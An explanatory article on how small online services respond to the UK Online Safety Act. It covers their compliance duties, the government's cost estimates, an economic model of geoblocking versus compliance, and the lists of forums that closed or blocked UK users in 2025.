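# Geoblocking and market exit as small providers' response to online safety laws

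## What online safety laws ask of small services and how a service can withdraw

Geoblocking and market exit are ways an online service provider can respond to a country's law without complying with it. A geoblock denies access to visitors from a given country, usually based on their IP address, the number that identifies a device or network on the internet. Market exit is broader and covers any withdrawal of a service from a country's users, whether by a geoblock, by closing the whole site or by a licence that excludes the country.

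Geoblocking and market exit drew attention in 2025, when the main duties of the UK's Online Safety Act took effect. Parliament passed the Act in 2023 to make online services assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and of harm to children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes its codes and enforces it. Some small sites stopped operating instead of complying, and Neil Brown, an English internet lawyer, began keeping an "In Memoriam" list of them. According to net.wars' *A thousand small safety acts* (2025), some of the services on the list had moved or found new owners, and others were gone. The list did not include foreign sites that had blocked British visitors.

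### Who falls under the Act

Most of the small sites in question are user-to-user services, which section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines as internet services on which one user can encounter content that another user generated, uploaded or shared. A service qualifies if it has this function, even if nobody has shared anything or user content is only a small part of the site. If a company mainly sells its own goods but runs a customer forum on its website, the forum is a user-to-user service.

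The service must also have links with the United Kingdom, and any one of these is enough:

- it has a significant number of UK users;
- UK users are one of its target markets, or the only one;
- people in the UK can use it, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content presents a material risk of significant harm to them.

The Act can apply to providers wherever they live or have registered a company. No set number of UK users counts as "significant". In its *Overview of regulated services*, Ofcom tells providers only that they should be able to explain their judgement, especially if they conclude that their number of UK users is not significant. Visitors count whether or not they have an account, but only if they are in the UK. A harmless foreign forum with a handful of readers in the UK may well be outside the Act, but its owner cannot be sure, and a geoblock is an easy way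 to settle the doubt.

Ofcom estimates that over 100,000 services are in scope of the Online Safety Act, most of them operating from overseas. It says the true number is probably much higher but impracticable to count, so the estimate is best read as an order of magnitude. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026), the lawyer Graham Smith, a long-standing critic of the Act, cites the government's impact assessment, which estimated that 25,000 British providers were in scope. Of these, 80%, or about 20,000, were micro-businesses with fewer than ten employees. The Act has no minimum size and no general exemption for non-commercial sites, so it also covers volunteer-run forums. By contrast, duties under the EU's Digital Services Act rise in tiers with the type and size of the service. Smith warns that rules designed with algorithmic social media in mind will probably fit badly with what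 may be the great majority of services under the Online Safety Act.

### What a small service has to do

Ofcom has tried to calm small providers by stressing how short the list is for a service with low risks. Putting its advice to them together with Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026), the work comes to this:

- a written assessment of the risk of illegal content;
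- a children's access assessment, to establish whether children are likely to use the service;
- terms and conditions that users can find and understand;
- a way for users to report content and complain, with a process behind it;
- the ability to review content and take it down quickly once the provider has reason to think it illegal;
- a named person who answers for compliance and whom Ofcom can contact.

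The risk assessment, the least familiar item, requires the provider to consider 17 kinds of priority illegal content separately, including terrorism, fraud, grooming, drugs, foreign interference and animal cruelty. For each, the provider judges how likely it is to appear on the service and how much damage it would do, then rates the risk as negligible, low, medium or high. The Act makes more than 130 criminal offences a priority, and the law firm Wiggin (2026) reported that this breadth obliges even Ofcom to be selective. The provider keeps a written record, reviews it about once a year and does a new assessment before any significant change to the service.

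IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, estimates in *Navigating the UK Online Safety Act* that compliance would take one person with a hobby forum four to eight hours. The figure is an informed guess rather than a measurement. It applies to small, low-risk services that do not serve children, and assumes the administrator can adapt assessments that others have published. IFTAS also notes that such services have no duty to scan content proactively.

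The list of measures grows with a service's risk. Ofcom calls a service "single-risk" if it has a medium or high rating for one kind of illegal content and "multi-risk" if it has two or more such ratings, with further measures at each step. Some measures apply only to large services, which Ofcom defines as those with at least 7 million UK users a month, but measures based on risk also apply to small services. In 2026, for instance, Ofcom drafted a measure under which services compare uploaded pictures with digital fingerprints of known intimate images shared without consent. The *Explanatory memorandum* to the draft amendments includes smaller services if their risk is high enough. Ofcom calls a service "small but risky" if it has few users or staff and a high risk of serious harm.

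Every provider must also assess whether children are likely to access its service. A provider can rule children out at the first stage only if it already uses highly effective age assurance, meaning a reliable method of checking or estimating age, together with controls that keep out anyone it has not identified as an adult. All other providers must consider whether a significant number of children use the service, for which there is no fixed threshold, or whether it is of a kind likely to attract them. If neither applies, the provider repeats the assessment within a year. If either does, it must carry out a separate children's risk assessment. Ofcom's *Protection of children duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026) sets out what this must cover: four kinds of "primary priority" content (pornography, and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders), eight further kinds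 such as bullying and violent content, and anything else that poses a material risk to children. A service that allows any of the four primary kinds must use highly effective age assurance to keep children away from them. A service that bans all four for everybody is exempt from that particular requirement, an option open to many general-interest forums. IFTAS advises that anyone operating a service aimed at children will need a lawyer.

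These duties have also changed. According to Ofcom's *Important dates for online safety compliance*, every user-to-user service in scope has had to report any child sexual abuse content it detects to the National Crime Agency since 7 April 2026. Ofcom's *Online safety regulatory documents* shows that the regulator replaced its illegal content code for user-to-user services at the end of September 2026 and again about five weeks later. Someone running a quiet model railway forum has to read the changes to learn that few of them matter much to it.

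Schedule 13 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets the maximum penalty at £18 million or 10% of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* explains that qualifying revenue is global revenue from the relevant parts of regulated services. Ten per cent exceeds £18 million only when that revenue is above £180 million, so the maximum for every small provider is £18 million, even if the site earns nothing. The provider can be a private person, because Ofcom's *Regulation checker* identifies the provider as the entity that controls who can use the user-to-user part of the service or, if no entity has that control, the individual or individuals who do.

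Ofcom is unlikely to fine a volunteer £18 million. A penalty must be proportionate to the failure, and Ofcom has told small services that it will usually raise concerns and give them a chance to fix problems before it takes formal action. It has also said that it does not aim to penalise small, low-risk services that try in good faith to comply. But Ofcom's assurances are not binding law, so a cautious person without a legal department may still worry about the statutory maximum.

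### The provider's options

The obvious course is to comply, which for a low-risk service means doing what is listed above. The alternatives differ in how much of the service remains.

A provider can remove features to take its service out of scope. Parliament exempted services on which the only user content is email, text messages or one-to-one live voice calls, and services on which users can only comment on or review the provider's own content. A hobby magazine that closes its forum but keeps the comments under its articles is therefore no longer subject to the user-to-user duties. It would have to remove the forum even if nobody used it, because the exemption depends on what the software allows. Removing a feature can also make compliance easier for a service that stays in scope. Ofcom names group messaging among the features most strongly linked to content harmful to children, so a site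 that drops it has less to explain in its assessment.

A service can close, or its owner can hand it to someone willing to take on the duties. It can also move its community to a group on a large platform. Under Ofcom's definition, the company that controls access to that platform should then be responsible for the duties, and the volunteer who ran the original service goes back to being an ordinary user or moderator. Brown also points to services that people now decide not to start, which cannot appear in any list of services that have withdrawn.

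A provider can ignore the law and risk enforcement. DLA Piper (2025) reported that Ofcom had fined one provider £20,000, plus a further £100 a day, for failing to answer its requests for information. Ofcom can also apply for a business disruption measure, a court order that makes third parties such as internet providers cut off or stop supporting a service. Ofcom (2026) describes recovering a fine as relatively straightforward when the provider has assets in the UK, since British courts can send bailiffs to seize them. If the assets are abroad, recovery may depend on whether a foreign court will recognise a UK judgment and whether Ofcom can identify someone to serve with papers.

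A service can also geoblock the UK, and the effect depends on where its users are, not where it is run. A chess forum run from Germany whose members are 3% British would lose only those members and could carry on. A forum for allotment holders in Leeds would lock out everybody it exists for, so for a British community site withdrawal usually means closure. A British developer with a worldwide audience could block the UK and keep most of the traffic, but would be unable to open the site at home. A foreign-run site for British expatriates' families might not survive a block.

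An operator's personal ties to a country can also influence the decision to block it. One site operator, who posts on Hacker News as aphyr, geoblocked the UK as a precaution and cited regular visits there as a reason.

Closures will therefore tend to involve British services, and geoblocks foreign ones. A closure is usually visible because there is a farewell notice and members are upset, but a British user may never learn of a geoblock without trying to visit the site. Since most services in scope operate from overseas, a list of closed British forums could miss most withdrawals.

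### How a geoblock works

When somebody opens a web page, the site's server receives a request from an IP address. Internet registries hand out these addresses in blocks to network operators, and commercial databases record which country each block appears to serve. A site that geoblocks the UK checks each visitor's address against such a database before it does anything else. If the address is listed under the UK, the server sends back a refusal, often a short page giving the reason. Other visitors get the site as usual. Many small sites pay a company to filter their traffic, and for them a geoblock can be a single setting in a control panel.

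Geoblocking uses the location of a network connection to infer where a person is. Location databases lag behind when network operators move addresses between countries, and large employers may send all their staff's traffic through a single office abroad. As a result, some people in Britain will reach the service by accident, and some people outside Britain will be blocked.

A geoblock can also fail because it is poorly maintained. Blocking a site's main address does not block a copy hosted elsewhere. MLex's *Platforms must actively maintain geoblocks to comply with law, UK regulator says* (2025) reported that a suicide forum had introduced a block in July 2025 but a mirror site stayed open to UK users. Ofcom later found that the forum's registered UK members could still log in, and the forum closed that route in 2026. Even then, a very small number of existing members kept their access for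 technical reasons that did not appear to be the provider's doing.

Virtual private networks (VPNs) weaken every block of this type. A VPN routes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the site receives that server's address and looks up the wrong country. People use VPNs for ordinary privacy and security reasons, but ISPreview reported that many also adopted them to avoid the age checks introduced under the Act. A geoblock is best thought of as a barrier to most visitors but not to determined ones.

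### Ofcom's position

Ofcom accepts geoblocking. In *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* (2025), it says that some services might restrict access from UK IP addresses instead of taking steps to protect UK users, and that this is "their choice". The provider must keep the block up consistently and must not encourage UK users to get round it, for example with information about VPNs or a link to one.

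In the first version of its wording, from April 2025, Ofcom wrote that a restriction had to be effective for the service to fall out of scope, and that the key test remained whether the service had links to the UK. The October 2025 version no longer specifies when a blocked service falls outside the Act. Ofcom now commits to assessing each block case by case and considering it when deciding whether enforcement would make people in the UK any safer. This describes Ofcom's priorities but does not guarantee that a geoblock ends the provider's duties.

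For a low-risk site, the difference has little practical effect. A working block leaves it with few or no UK users and no UK target market, and the remaining test, whether people in the UK can use the service, applies only where there is also a material risk of significant harm. A dangerous site that people can still reach through a VPN is a harder case. Ofcom decided such a case in July 2026, when it announced that the suicide forum's repaired geoblock was the most it could obtain under the Act. Ofcom reasoned that the law gives it no power over how people outside the UK use a site, and that without continuing non-compliance it had no grounds to ask a court to make internet providers block the forum.

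## Cost estimates and the economics of withdrawing

Because Ofcom accepts geoblocks, a provider can weigh the cost of complying with the Online Safety Act against the low cost of blocking UK users. The UK government estimated the cost of complying in an impact assessment, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology revised in 2024, after Parliament had passed the Act. The figures cover organisations based in the UK and are in 2019 prices, so the equivalents today are higher.

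### What the government expected firms to pay

The department estimated the direct cost to business at about £263 million a year. It expected extra content moderation to make up roughly 90% of firms' compliance spending after the first year. It expected no extra moderation spending from low-risk firms, or from mid-risk firms with fewer than 50 employees, so most of the total cost falls on larger companies.

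| | Micro (under 10 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms in scope | 80.8% | 4.9% | 11.6% | 2.7% |
| Share of total cost | 5.3% | 0.7% | 28.0% | 65.9% |
| One-off transition cost, low risk | £3,720 | £7,200 | £7,000 | £18,300 |
| Routine yearly cost, low risk | £87 | £87 | £300 | £599 |
| Yearly cost with extra moderation and a risk assessment from scratch, high risk | £8,500 | £50,800 | £321,000 | £4.24 million |

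The last row applies only to a minority of firms. The department assumed that 25% of high-risk firms and 10% of medium and large mid-risk firms would need more moderation. It also assumed that only 2.5% of businesses would have to pay for a full risk assessment because they had never done one. For a low-risk micro firm in that position, the yearly cost rises from £87 to £6,040. Another 10% of firms had no way for users to report content, and building one adds about £900 to their transition cost.

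The department did not label these costs as yearly, but they cannot be ten-year totals. It set extra moderation at 7.5% of a year's turnover for the biggest platforms and about 1.8% for other firms. Dividing each moderation cost by its percentage gives the same average turnover for a large firm, around £240 million, which is plausible for one year. The £87 roughly covers three and a half hours of a lawyer's and a manager's time on the risk assessment. The department expected that cost to halve after the first year of compliance.

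Nearly all of the £3,720 is also the cost of time. In the government's model, the head of a micro firm spends 30 to 55 hours reading Ofcom's guidance and codes and then, in the central estimate, another 40 hours adding the rules on illegal content to the site's own moderation guidance. The department valued this time at a chief executive's wage of about £39 an hour, so 80 hours come to £3,100. The estimated cost is slightly higher for a small firm than for a medium one because the model assumes that the boss does the reading in a small firm, while lower-paid regulatory staff do it in a medium one.

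Earlier versions of the assessment assumed that companies would spend much less time reading the rules. Horten (2022), in *2 billion cost to British businesses for Online Safety Bill*, criticised the 2021 version for allowing each company two to six hours at £20.66 an hour, and asked how many internet lawyers would work for that rate. The department later conceded that it had significantly underestimated the cost of reading the rules. Its estimate for all firms rose from £9.2 million in 2021 to £53.6 million in 2024, mainly because Ofcom had by then published long drafts of its guidance. The newer version still uses a lawyer's wage of about £39 an hour. A hobbyist would have to hire a law firm, which normally charges several times as much.

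IFTAS's estimate of four to eight hours for a low-risk hobby forum is about a tenth of the government's figure. The government's estimate is for a chief executive who reads everything and writes new guidance, while IFTAS's is for a forum owner who adapts an assessment that somebody else has published. IFTAS's figure is probably closer to the time a sensible volunteer would spend after finding good advice, and the government's is closer to what a conscientious one would need without it.

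### Who carries the heavier burden

The independent Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks the quality of government impact assessments, rated the assessment fit for purpose in its opinion, *The Online Safety Act 2023* (2024). The RPC called the analysis of small firms strong, noting that medium and large businesses would bear around 94% of costs. The department concluded that costs would not fall disproportionately on small and micro businesses.

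Large firms face much higher costs in absolute terms. Dividing each group's total cost by its number of firms gives about £5,500 over ten years for the average micro firm and about £2 million for the average large one. But a fair comparison must also account for what each firm earns, which the department did not do. The moderation figures imply that the average micro firm has a turnover of about £140,000 a year. Multiplying each group's implied average turnover by its number of firms gives micro firms roughly 1.3% of the turnover of all firms in scope, yet they bear 5.3% of the cost, about four times their share. Small firms, with 10 to 49 staff, bear less than their share. These numbers are rough because they use averages for British firms in general, not for websites, but by this estimate the relative burden falls on the very smallest organisations.

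Whether compliance is a greater burden for small or large firms depends on the type of cost. For the average micro firm, an initial £3,720 and £87 a year for ten years add up to about 3.3% of one year's turnover. The same two items add up to 0.01% for a large firm. Extra moderation is a greater burden for large firms, because one that has to pay for it spends about 1.8% of its turnover every year, or nearly 18% of one year's turnover over the decade.

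The assessment's figures for micro firms are probably its weakest. The department's researchers examined a sample of 500 businesses from an official register, which would not normally include a private person who runs a forum. The department then added charities and known types of platform that the sample had missed. To estimate costs, the researchers approached 118 organisations and interviewed 30, including 13 of the 16 most used social media sites in the UK. Only two platforms gave a price for a risk assessment, £2,500 and £10,000, and the department used the midpoint.

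The assumption that nearly all firms already assess their risks also fits companies better than volunteers. Few people who run a bell-ringing forum, for example, will have written an assessment of its terrorism risk before 2025. The £6,000 figure is derived from platforms with much more to assess, so the cost to volunteers is probably lower, somewhere between a few hours' work and the official £3,720. No official survey has measured it.

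### Why the government expected few withdrawals

The department considered whether providers might leave the UK. It reasoned that an online service, unlike a factory, has no limited output to divert to a better market, so a provider will stay as long as the benefit of serving a country exceeds the cost of complying there. Since it had estimated a modest cost for each business, it judged the likelihood of withdrawal minimal.

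This reasoning lacks evidence of how much small foreign sites benefit from British users. To show the value of the UK market, the department cited large platforms such as Facebook, Google, Amazon and eBay, noting, for example, that Britain supplied 18% of eBay's traffic. It gave no such figure for a small foreign site. A cost of a few thousand pounds will not drive away a company with millions of British customers, but it could easily exceed everything a hobby site abroad gains from its British readers.

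The department was less confident about competition. It recognised that new firms might see compliance as a barrier to entry, and that the costs might force out a fast-growing service if it became high-risk before it had the money to comply. It also noted that Facebook and a much smaller social network could fall into the same risk tier and owe the same duties, which Facebook could afford far more easily. But it pointed out that the main online markets were already uncompetitive, and it relied on Ofcom to enforce the duties proportionately. Similarly, it said the effect on innovation by start-ups would depend on how proportionate the system was.

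It did expect some services to remove features. A shop or law firm that offers a forum as an extra might decide that the forum is not worth the cost and drop it. In interviews for Ofcom's later *Online Safety Business Survey* (2026), staff at one service said it had moved its user forum to Facebook because it could not afford the additional moderation.

The RPC found the analysis of trade and competition particularly strong, but wanted the department to discuss small providers' limited resources for compliance and whether the costs could deter start-ups. It also asked how the department had assessed the risk of disinvestment in light of similar laws in Germany and the EU. Its "fit for purpose" rating covers the estimate of direct business costs and the quality of the small-business assessment, not the prediction that few services would withdraw.

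### The decision as an inequality

The department's test compares one benefit with one cost. A small provider has more to weigh, because it can also geoblock the country or ignore the law. The following terms describe its position over a fixed period, such as ten years:

- *N* is the number of users in the country.
- *v* is what one of those users is worth to the provider over the period. It includes advertising revenue and donations, and for a volunteer also the satisfaction of running the site.
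- *F* is the fixed compliance cost, which hardly varies with the number of users.
- *c* is the compliance cost for each user, for example for moderation or age checks.
- *R* is the remaining legal risk, meaning the amount the provider would pay to be free of the chance of a penalty despite an honest attempt to comply.
- *G* is the cost of a geoblock, including its upkeep and any users elsewhere who are lost by mistake.
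- *P* is the expected penalty for ignoring the law: the probability of enforcement multiplied by what it would cost the provider.

Complying is worth *Nv − Nc − F − R*. Geoblocking is worth *−G*, since the provider loses the country's users and pays for the block. Ignoring the law is worth *Nv − P*. A provider that follows this calculation will geoblock when both of these hold:

*N(v − c) − F − R < −G*

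*Nv − P < −G*

The first condition means that the country's users are worth too little to justify compliance, and the second that ignoring the law is too risky. If only the first holds, the provider does best to keep serving the country without complying.

The first condition sets a minimum audience size. If each user brings in more than they cost (*v* is larger than *c*), compliance makes more financial sense than a geoblock only when the number of users, *N*, is greater than *(F + R − G) / (v − c)*. Higher fixed costs and legal risk raise this threshold, and more valuable users lower it. If each user costs more than they bring in, no audience is large enough.

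A provider choosing between complying with the law and ignoring it keeps its users either way. Their value therefore doesn't affect the choice, and complying is better only if *P* is greater than *F + Nc + R*. A large audience is a reason to comply only if it makes enforcement more likely or more expensive for the provider, as it generally will.

The same terms, with small changes, cover the other forms of withdrawal. If a provider closes the site, *G* must include the value of all users outside the country, because they lose the site too. If it removes a feature, *v* is the value of that feature alone, which may be small even if the rest of the site is profitable.

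### A worked example

If a foreign forum with 1,000 UK users faced the same costs as a low-risk British micro firm, it would pay £3,720 at the start and £87 a year for ten years. The total would be £4,590, or £4.59 per UK user. If the yearly cost halved after the first year, as the government expected, the total per user would fall to about £4.20. Without that reduction, and leaving aside legal risk and the cost of a geoblock, the forum would be better off complying if each UK user were worth more than about 46p a year to its owner. With only 50 UK users, each would have to be worth more than £9 a year.

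A large mid-risk platform with 10 million UK users pays £18,400 at the start and £599 a year. Over ten years this comes to £24,390, or about a quarter of a penny per user. The forum therefore pays nearly 1,900 times as much per user.

If the platform is among the minority that must add moderation, it pays about £4.24 million a year instead, or £42.4 million over ten years. That is about £4.24 per user, almost the same as for the forum. Most of the platform's moderation cost falls under *Nc*, the part that grows with the number of users, because more users post more content, while all of the forum's cost falls under *F*, the fixed part.

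A small firm's disadvantage thus depends on which costs apply. Reading guidance and writing assessments cost less per user for a larger firm. Size is much less of an advantage in moderation, and suppliers of age checks largely charge by the check, so a site with more users pays more. The large platform also has revenue to cover its costs, while the forum may have none. If the platform had the average large firm's turnover of £240 million, it would earn £24 a year from each user and spend about 42p of that on extra moderation.

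Small providers do not have to pay for Ofcom's regulatory work. The government recovers the cost through a fee on the industry, and Kendall (2025), in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, agreed to set the threshold for paying it at £250 million of qualifying worldwide revenue.

### What ignoring the law has cost so far

The risk of a fine has been very low for most providers. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's director for online safety reported 31 fines against 11 providers, totalling over £7 million (Griffiths, *Online Safety Act*, 2026). Two of the providers had paid a combined £135,000.

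The fines average about £70 for each of the 100,000 or more services in scope, and the money collected averages about £1.35. Both figures are far below the cost of compliance. They are crude averages, because Ofcom has concentrated on services that pose specific risks of harm, most of them overseas. A suicide forum or a pornography site without age checks is much more likely than average to be fined, and a gardening forum is much less likely. Ofcom also began only recently and may collect more in future.

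A provider abroad with no assets in Britain and no plans to visit would save money by ignoring the law. A site owner who geoblocks instead presumably has another motive, such as respect for the law or fear of an unlikely disaster. Careful providers are therefore more likely to withdraw than reckless ones. This matters for safety, because the careful ones were probably never the most dangerous.

### Why unpaid operators may leave anyway

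A volunteer's site often brings in no revenue. If the department's test is read literally, such a site should never have existed, because its owner was already paying for hosting. The value *v* must therefore consist mostly of enjoyment, friendship or a sense of duty. Hours of legal reading can directly reduce this value by turning a pastime into unpaid regulatory work. A forum owner with five free hours a week would need about four months to complete 80 hours of reading.

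An owner deciding whether to close a forum gives little weight to its benefit to users. If 1,000 members each value the forum at £20 a year, it creates £20,000 of value annually, but an owner who charges nothing receives none of it and may close the site over a one-off cost of £3,720. Economists call a benefit to other people a positive externality. The members could solve part of the problem by contributing £4 each, but they could not easily take over the owner's worry or legal responsibility. The same reasoning supports regulation, since a careless owner gives just as little weight to harm to users.

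A volunteer who runs a forum in their own name is also personally liable for any fine, and the £18 million maximum would bankrupt almost anyone. When a limited company is fined, normally only the company's assets are at risk.

Logarithmic utility, a standard economic model, can be used to estimate how much a person would pay to avoid such a tiny risk. It judges the severity of a loss by the proportion of the person's wealth that it takes. Suppose someone with £300,000, including a home, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 99% of it. The average loss is about £30, but in this model the person would pay about £138 to avoid the risk, nearly five times as much. A 1 in 10,000 chance is a high estimate for a hobby forum, since Ofcom has fined only 11 providers and chose them mainly for the harm they might cause.

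Ordinary risk aversion can therefore explain some withdrawals, but not all. For a foreign site with a few dozen British readers, £138 may well be more than those readers are worth to the owner, and a geoblock costs almost nothing. But £138 is not enough to make somebody abandon a forum that has been the centre of a British community for 20 years. The person in the example would have to put the chance of ruin at about 1 in 370 to value the risk at the government's £3,720. Anyone who closes a cherished site purely for fear of a fine either believes the danger is much greater than the record suggests or minds it far more than this model assumes.

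Owners can easily overestimate the danger, however, because nobody can tell them how likely it is. Many people dislike unknown odds more than known ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Ofcom's assurances to small sites should at least lower owners' estimates.

Owners may also be unsure what the law requires. The RPC asked the department to consider whether codes of practice might reduce legal certainty and increase "churn", the repeated work caused by changing rules. In Ofcom's survey of people whose job includes online safety, 46% said the requirements were difficult to understand. About 9% thought the Act did not apply to their organisation and 11% were unsure, although the researchers had selected services with a significant number of UK users or the UK as a target market. Hobbyists may well struggle to tell whether they are in scope too.

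This uncertainty makes a geoblock attractive even if compliance would turn out to be cheap. An owner has to do much of the reading to find out how little is required, and by then has already incurred most of the officially estimated cost. A geoblock takes minutes to set up without that reading. It is also reversible, so an owner can block first and see how Ofcom treats others. Ofcom's researchers spoke to a pornography provider that had done something similar for technical reasons, temporarily shutting its UK service because it could not easily introduce age checks.

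### Ofcom's reply and how far it holds

Ofcom has said that the costs for small sites "are likely to be negligible or in the small thousands at most". Its *Helping small services navigate the Online Safety Act* acknowledged that some smaller services felt they might have to shut down, but said this was unlikely. Ofcom's *Annex 1 further stakeholder responses* recognises that every provider faces a baseline cost, and that the total depends on the service's functions, risks and size.

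Ofcom has a reasonable case. Its upper figure agrees with the government's £3,720, and its lower figure agrees with IFTAS's estimate of four to eight hours, or about £160 to £310 at the government's rate. Ofcom also removed some measures for smaller low-risk services after receiving evidence that they were disproportionate, according to its *Our approach to developing Codes measures*. 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children, objected in *Holes not fixed* that the final code gave more consideration to business costs than to victims.

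Ofcom's range, from "negligible" to "small thousands" of pounds, includes both a site that can comply over a weekend and one with no budget that cannot afford to continue. A volunteer forum might pay a few hundred pounds a year for hosting, so a £3,000 compliance bill could equal about ten years of hosting.

The lower end also applies only if the service counts as low-risk. Ofcom's *Summary of our decisions* treats a service as low-risk if its provider has rated it low for every kind of illegal harm in a "suitable and sufficient" assessment. The owner therefore has to judge whether the service qualifies for the lighter treatment, and Ofcom can later disagree. Some owners may see this as a formality, but others may be nervous enough to pay for advice, and a few hours with a solicitor could cost more than everything else on the list.

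In early 2026, Ofcom surveyed people responsible for online safety at 125 services, more than 25 of them micro businesses. About 58% agreed that the Act was expensive to implement. Among those whose service had made changes, 33% to 36% rated each type of cost as high or very high, and 20% to 29% rated it as low or very low. "Very high" meant a threat to the organisation's long-term survival. Costs were highest for pornography services and services whose users had encountered illegal or harmful content, as one would expect from rules based on risk. One business reported paying $30,000 to $50,000 to integrate outside tools, then $5,000 to $10,000 a month.

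The survey cannot establish what compliance costs a hobby forum. The researchers found respondents through job titles on LinkedIn, which is a poor way to reach volunteers. They also sought services that still had UK users or aimed at the UK, so a site that had already closed or blocked the country would not have qualified. Ofcom warns that the sample is not representative. The results do show that amateurs are not the only ones who complain about cost, and that many providers found the cost bearable.

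On cost alone, Ofcom is mostly right about low-risk sites that have a British audience and someone willing to do the paperwork. Its argument is weakest for foreign owners who gain so little from British users that even a small cost is too much, and for individuals who fear the liability more than the work. Templates and online tools can reduce the work of compliance (*F*), which may be enough for an owner who is short of time, but they do much less to reduce the liability risk (*R*). An owner who is afraid of losing a home would need a lower statutory maximum penalty or a binding exemption, and Ofcom has no power to grant either.

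## Reports from small sites that closed, blocked British users or changed their minds

Many owners of small sites explained in a farewell notice or forum post why they had closed or blocked British users. These statements are the best evidence of how much cost, liability and confusion mattered to owners, because official surveys reached few volunteers who run sites. They are much weaker evidence of how many sites withdrew, and some of the best-known closures did not last.

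### The public tallies

Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, keeps a list called *Online Safety Act - shutdowns and site blocks*. In November 2025 it had 15 entries, each with a link to an archived page. The group had logged them all between 10 and 17 March 2025, just as the Act's first duties took effect. It was campaigning at the time to exempt small, harmless sites, and in *Free expression online* it urged supporters to write to their MPs before the sites closed. Anyone can submit a site to the list. azalemeth writes in *Impact of the Online Safety Act on Website Shutdowns and Geoblocking* that the discussion site raddle.me has also appeared on it.

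Archive Team, a volunteer group that saves copies of endangered websites, has a wiki page called *UK Online Safety Act 2023* with 21 entries. The page sorts them by outcome and gives a date for most announcements. Its newest information is from August 2025.

Hacker News users discussed Neil Brown's list, *In Memoriam* (2025), on 23 February 2025 in a thread also called *In memoriam* (2025). The most recent published count from the list is 22 forums, in Gilbert's article for a public policy institute at Cambridge, *Should the government repeal the Online Safety Act?* (2025).

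The lists overlap heavily. Together, Open Rights Group's and Archive Team's lists contain 23 separate decisions, counting the cycling forum LFGSS and its hosting platform Microcosm as one because the same person ran both. Brown's total of 22 is similar partly by coincidence, since he was counting closed forums and the 23 include geoblocks and dropped features. A few other cases appear in forum threads and in *Websites censored by Ofcom*, a list by the anti-censorship site Melon Farmers that includes hobby sites, file-sharing services and far-right platforms.

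Volunteers compiled these lists, and they contain errors. Open Rights Group lists Lobsters, a discussion site for programmers, as shutting down, although its administrator only planned a geoblock. It lists Microcosm under the name of the social media server where the owner announced the closure. Archive Team dates one football forum's farewell message to 25 March 2025, but Open Rights Group links to a copy saved on 3 January. The lists are fairly reliable about what owners announced, but much less reliable about what happened afterwards.

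The table gives the last known outcome for the better-documented cases. Most of the details come from Open Rights Group and Archive Team.

| Site | What it is | Size, where known | Last known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEXUS forums | Computing and gaming forum | About 310,000 registered users | Closed on 1 March 2025 |
| Urban Dead | Online zombie game | Over 1,500 active players | Announced closure for 14 March 2025 |
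| Dads with Kids | Support forum for separated fathers | | Closed on 16 March 2025 |
| Green Living Forum | Forum on sustainable living | Just under 500,000 posts | Announced closure for 15 March 2025 |
| awscommunity.social | Social media server for users of Amazon's cloud | About 300 users | Offline by 25 March 2025 |
| Microcosm | Host of about 300 forums | About 275,000 users a month | Most forums reportedly closed in March 2025 |
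| LFGSS | London cycling forum | Over 50,000 users a month at its peak | Closed, then back online by September 2025 |
| The Hamster Forum | Pet care forum | | Closed in March 2025, reopened two months later |
| lemmy.zip | Technology and gaming community | About 260 users a day | Geoblock announced for 16 February 2025 |
| Haiku forums | Forum for an open-source operating system | | Announced a geoblock for before 16 March 2025 |
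| repo.or.cz | Host for programmers' code | | Geoblock since 29 July 2025 |
| Lobsters | Programmers' discussion site | About 2,500 active users and 110,000 readers a day | Dropped its planned geoblock |
| Charlbury in the Cotswolds | Town website and forum | | Closed its debate board |
| mIRC forums | Forum for a chat program | | Disabled private messages on 31 March 2025 |
| Miraheze | Host for wikis | | Disabled private messaging in July 2025 |

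### Closures

Most of the closing notices are short. Dads with Kids said it closed because of the new legislation's requirements and that former members had moved to Discord, a large American chat platform. HEXUS closed its forums and announced that it would delete everything except comments on its news and reviews. Some of its members moved to a forum outside the UK. The Green Living Forum, which had run since 2006, directed its members to another forum.

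The Chaos Engine closed its old forum and set up an invitation-only replacement. Requiring invitations does not exempt a forum from the Act, though it may keep out troublemakers.

Eastleigh Online, a local site, was unusually candid in saying that activity on its forum had been declining naturally. It said private messaging was the deciding factor, because a small volunteer-run platform could not easily provide the controls and liability cover it thought the Act required. The Act probably brought forward a closure that was coming anyway, perhaps by months or by years, but a tally has to record it as either caused by the Act or not.

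It is sometimes hard to tell whether a site closed. Open Rights Group's list gives a shutdown date of 16 March 2025 for Red Passion, a Wrexham football fansite dating from the mid-1990s, but describes it only as closed to new registrations.

### Geoblocks

Owners who blocked the UK were more likely to object to the law on principle. Attenborough (2025), in *Hamster forum and local residents’ websites shut down by new internet laws*, reports that Lemmy.zip's hosts, who run the site from Finland, called the Act a step towards a British version of China's "great firewall". The site had about 260 users a day worldwide, so blocking the UK can't have lost it many.

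Kandi Patterns, a site for people who make bead bracelets, tells British visitors that its block is temporary. It attributes the block to the risk of fines and a list of demands, some of which it says are too expensive or complicated for such a small website.

Kandi Patterns and repo.or.cz introduced their blocks in July 2025, when the duties to protect children took effect. Miraheze disabled private messaging the same month. Open Rights Group had logged its 15 entries by mid-March, so its list leaves out these changes, which came after the first deadline.

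Kyle Kingsbury, the site operator who posts on Hacker News as aphyr, based his block on a presentation that Ofcom gave to small providers in February 2025. Paraphrasing a video, he says Ofcom told them it intended to target "one-man bands" that failed, for example, to assess risks to children or check ages, and that it would consider a geoblock compliant. In a written statement the following month, which Attenborough quotes, Ofcom instead said it was initially prioritising services that posed particular risks because of their size or nature.

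The two accounts can both be true. A pornography site with one employee and no age checks is a "one-man band", and Ofcom would certainly want to pursue it. But a small provider who hears that phrase in a talk could reasonably think it includes them. Kingsbury was also right that a geoblock would probably satisfy Ofcom. The regulator later closed several investigations into file-sharing services after they blocked the UK, though it kept such sites on a watchlist.

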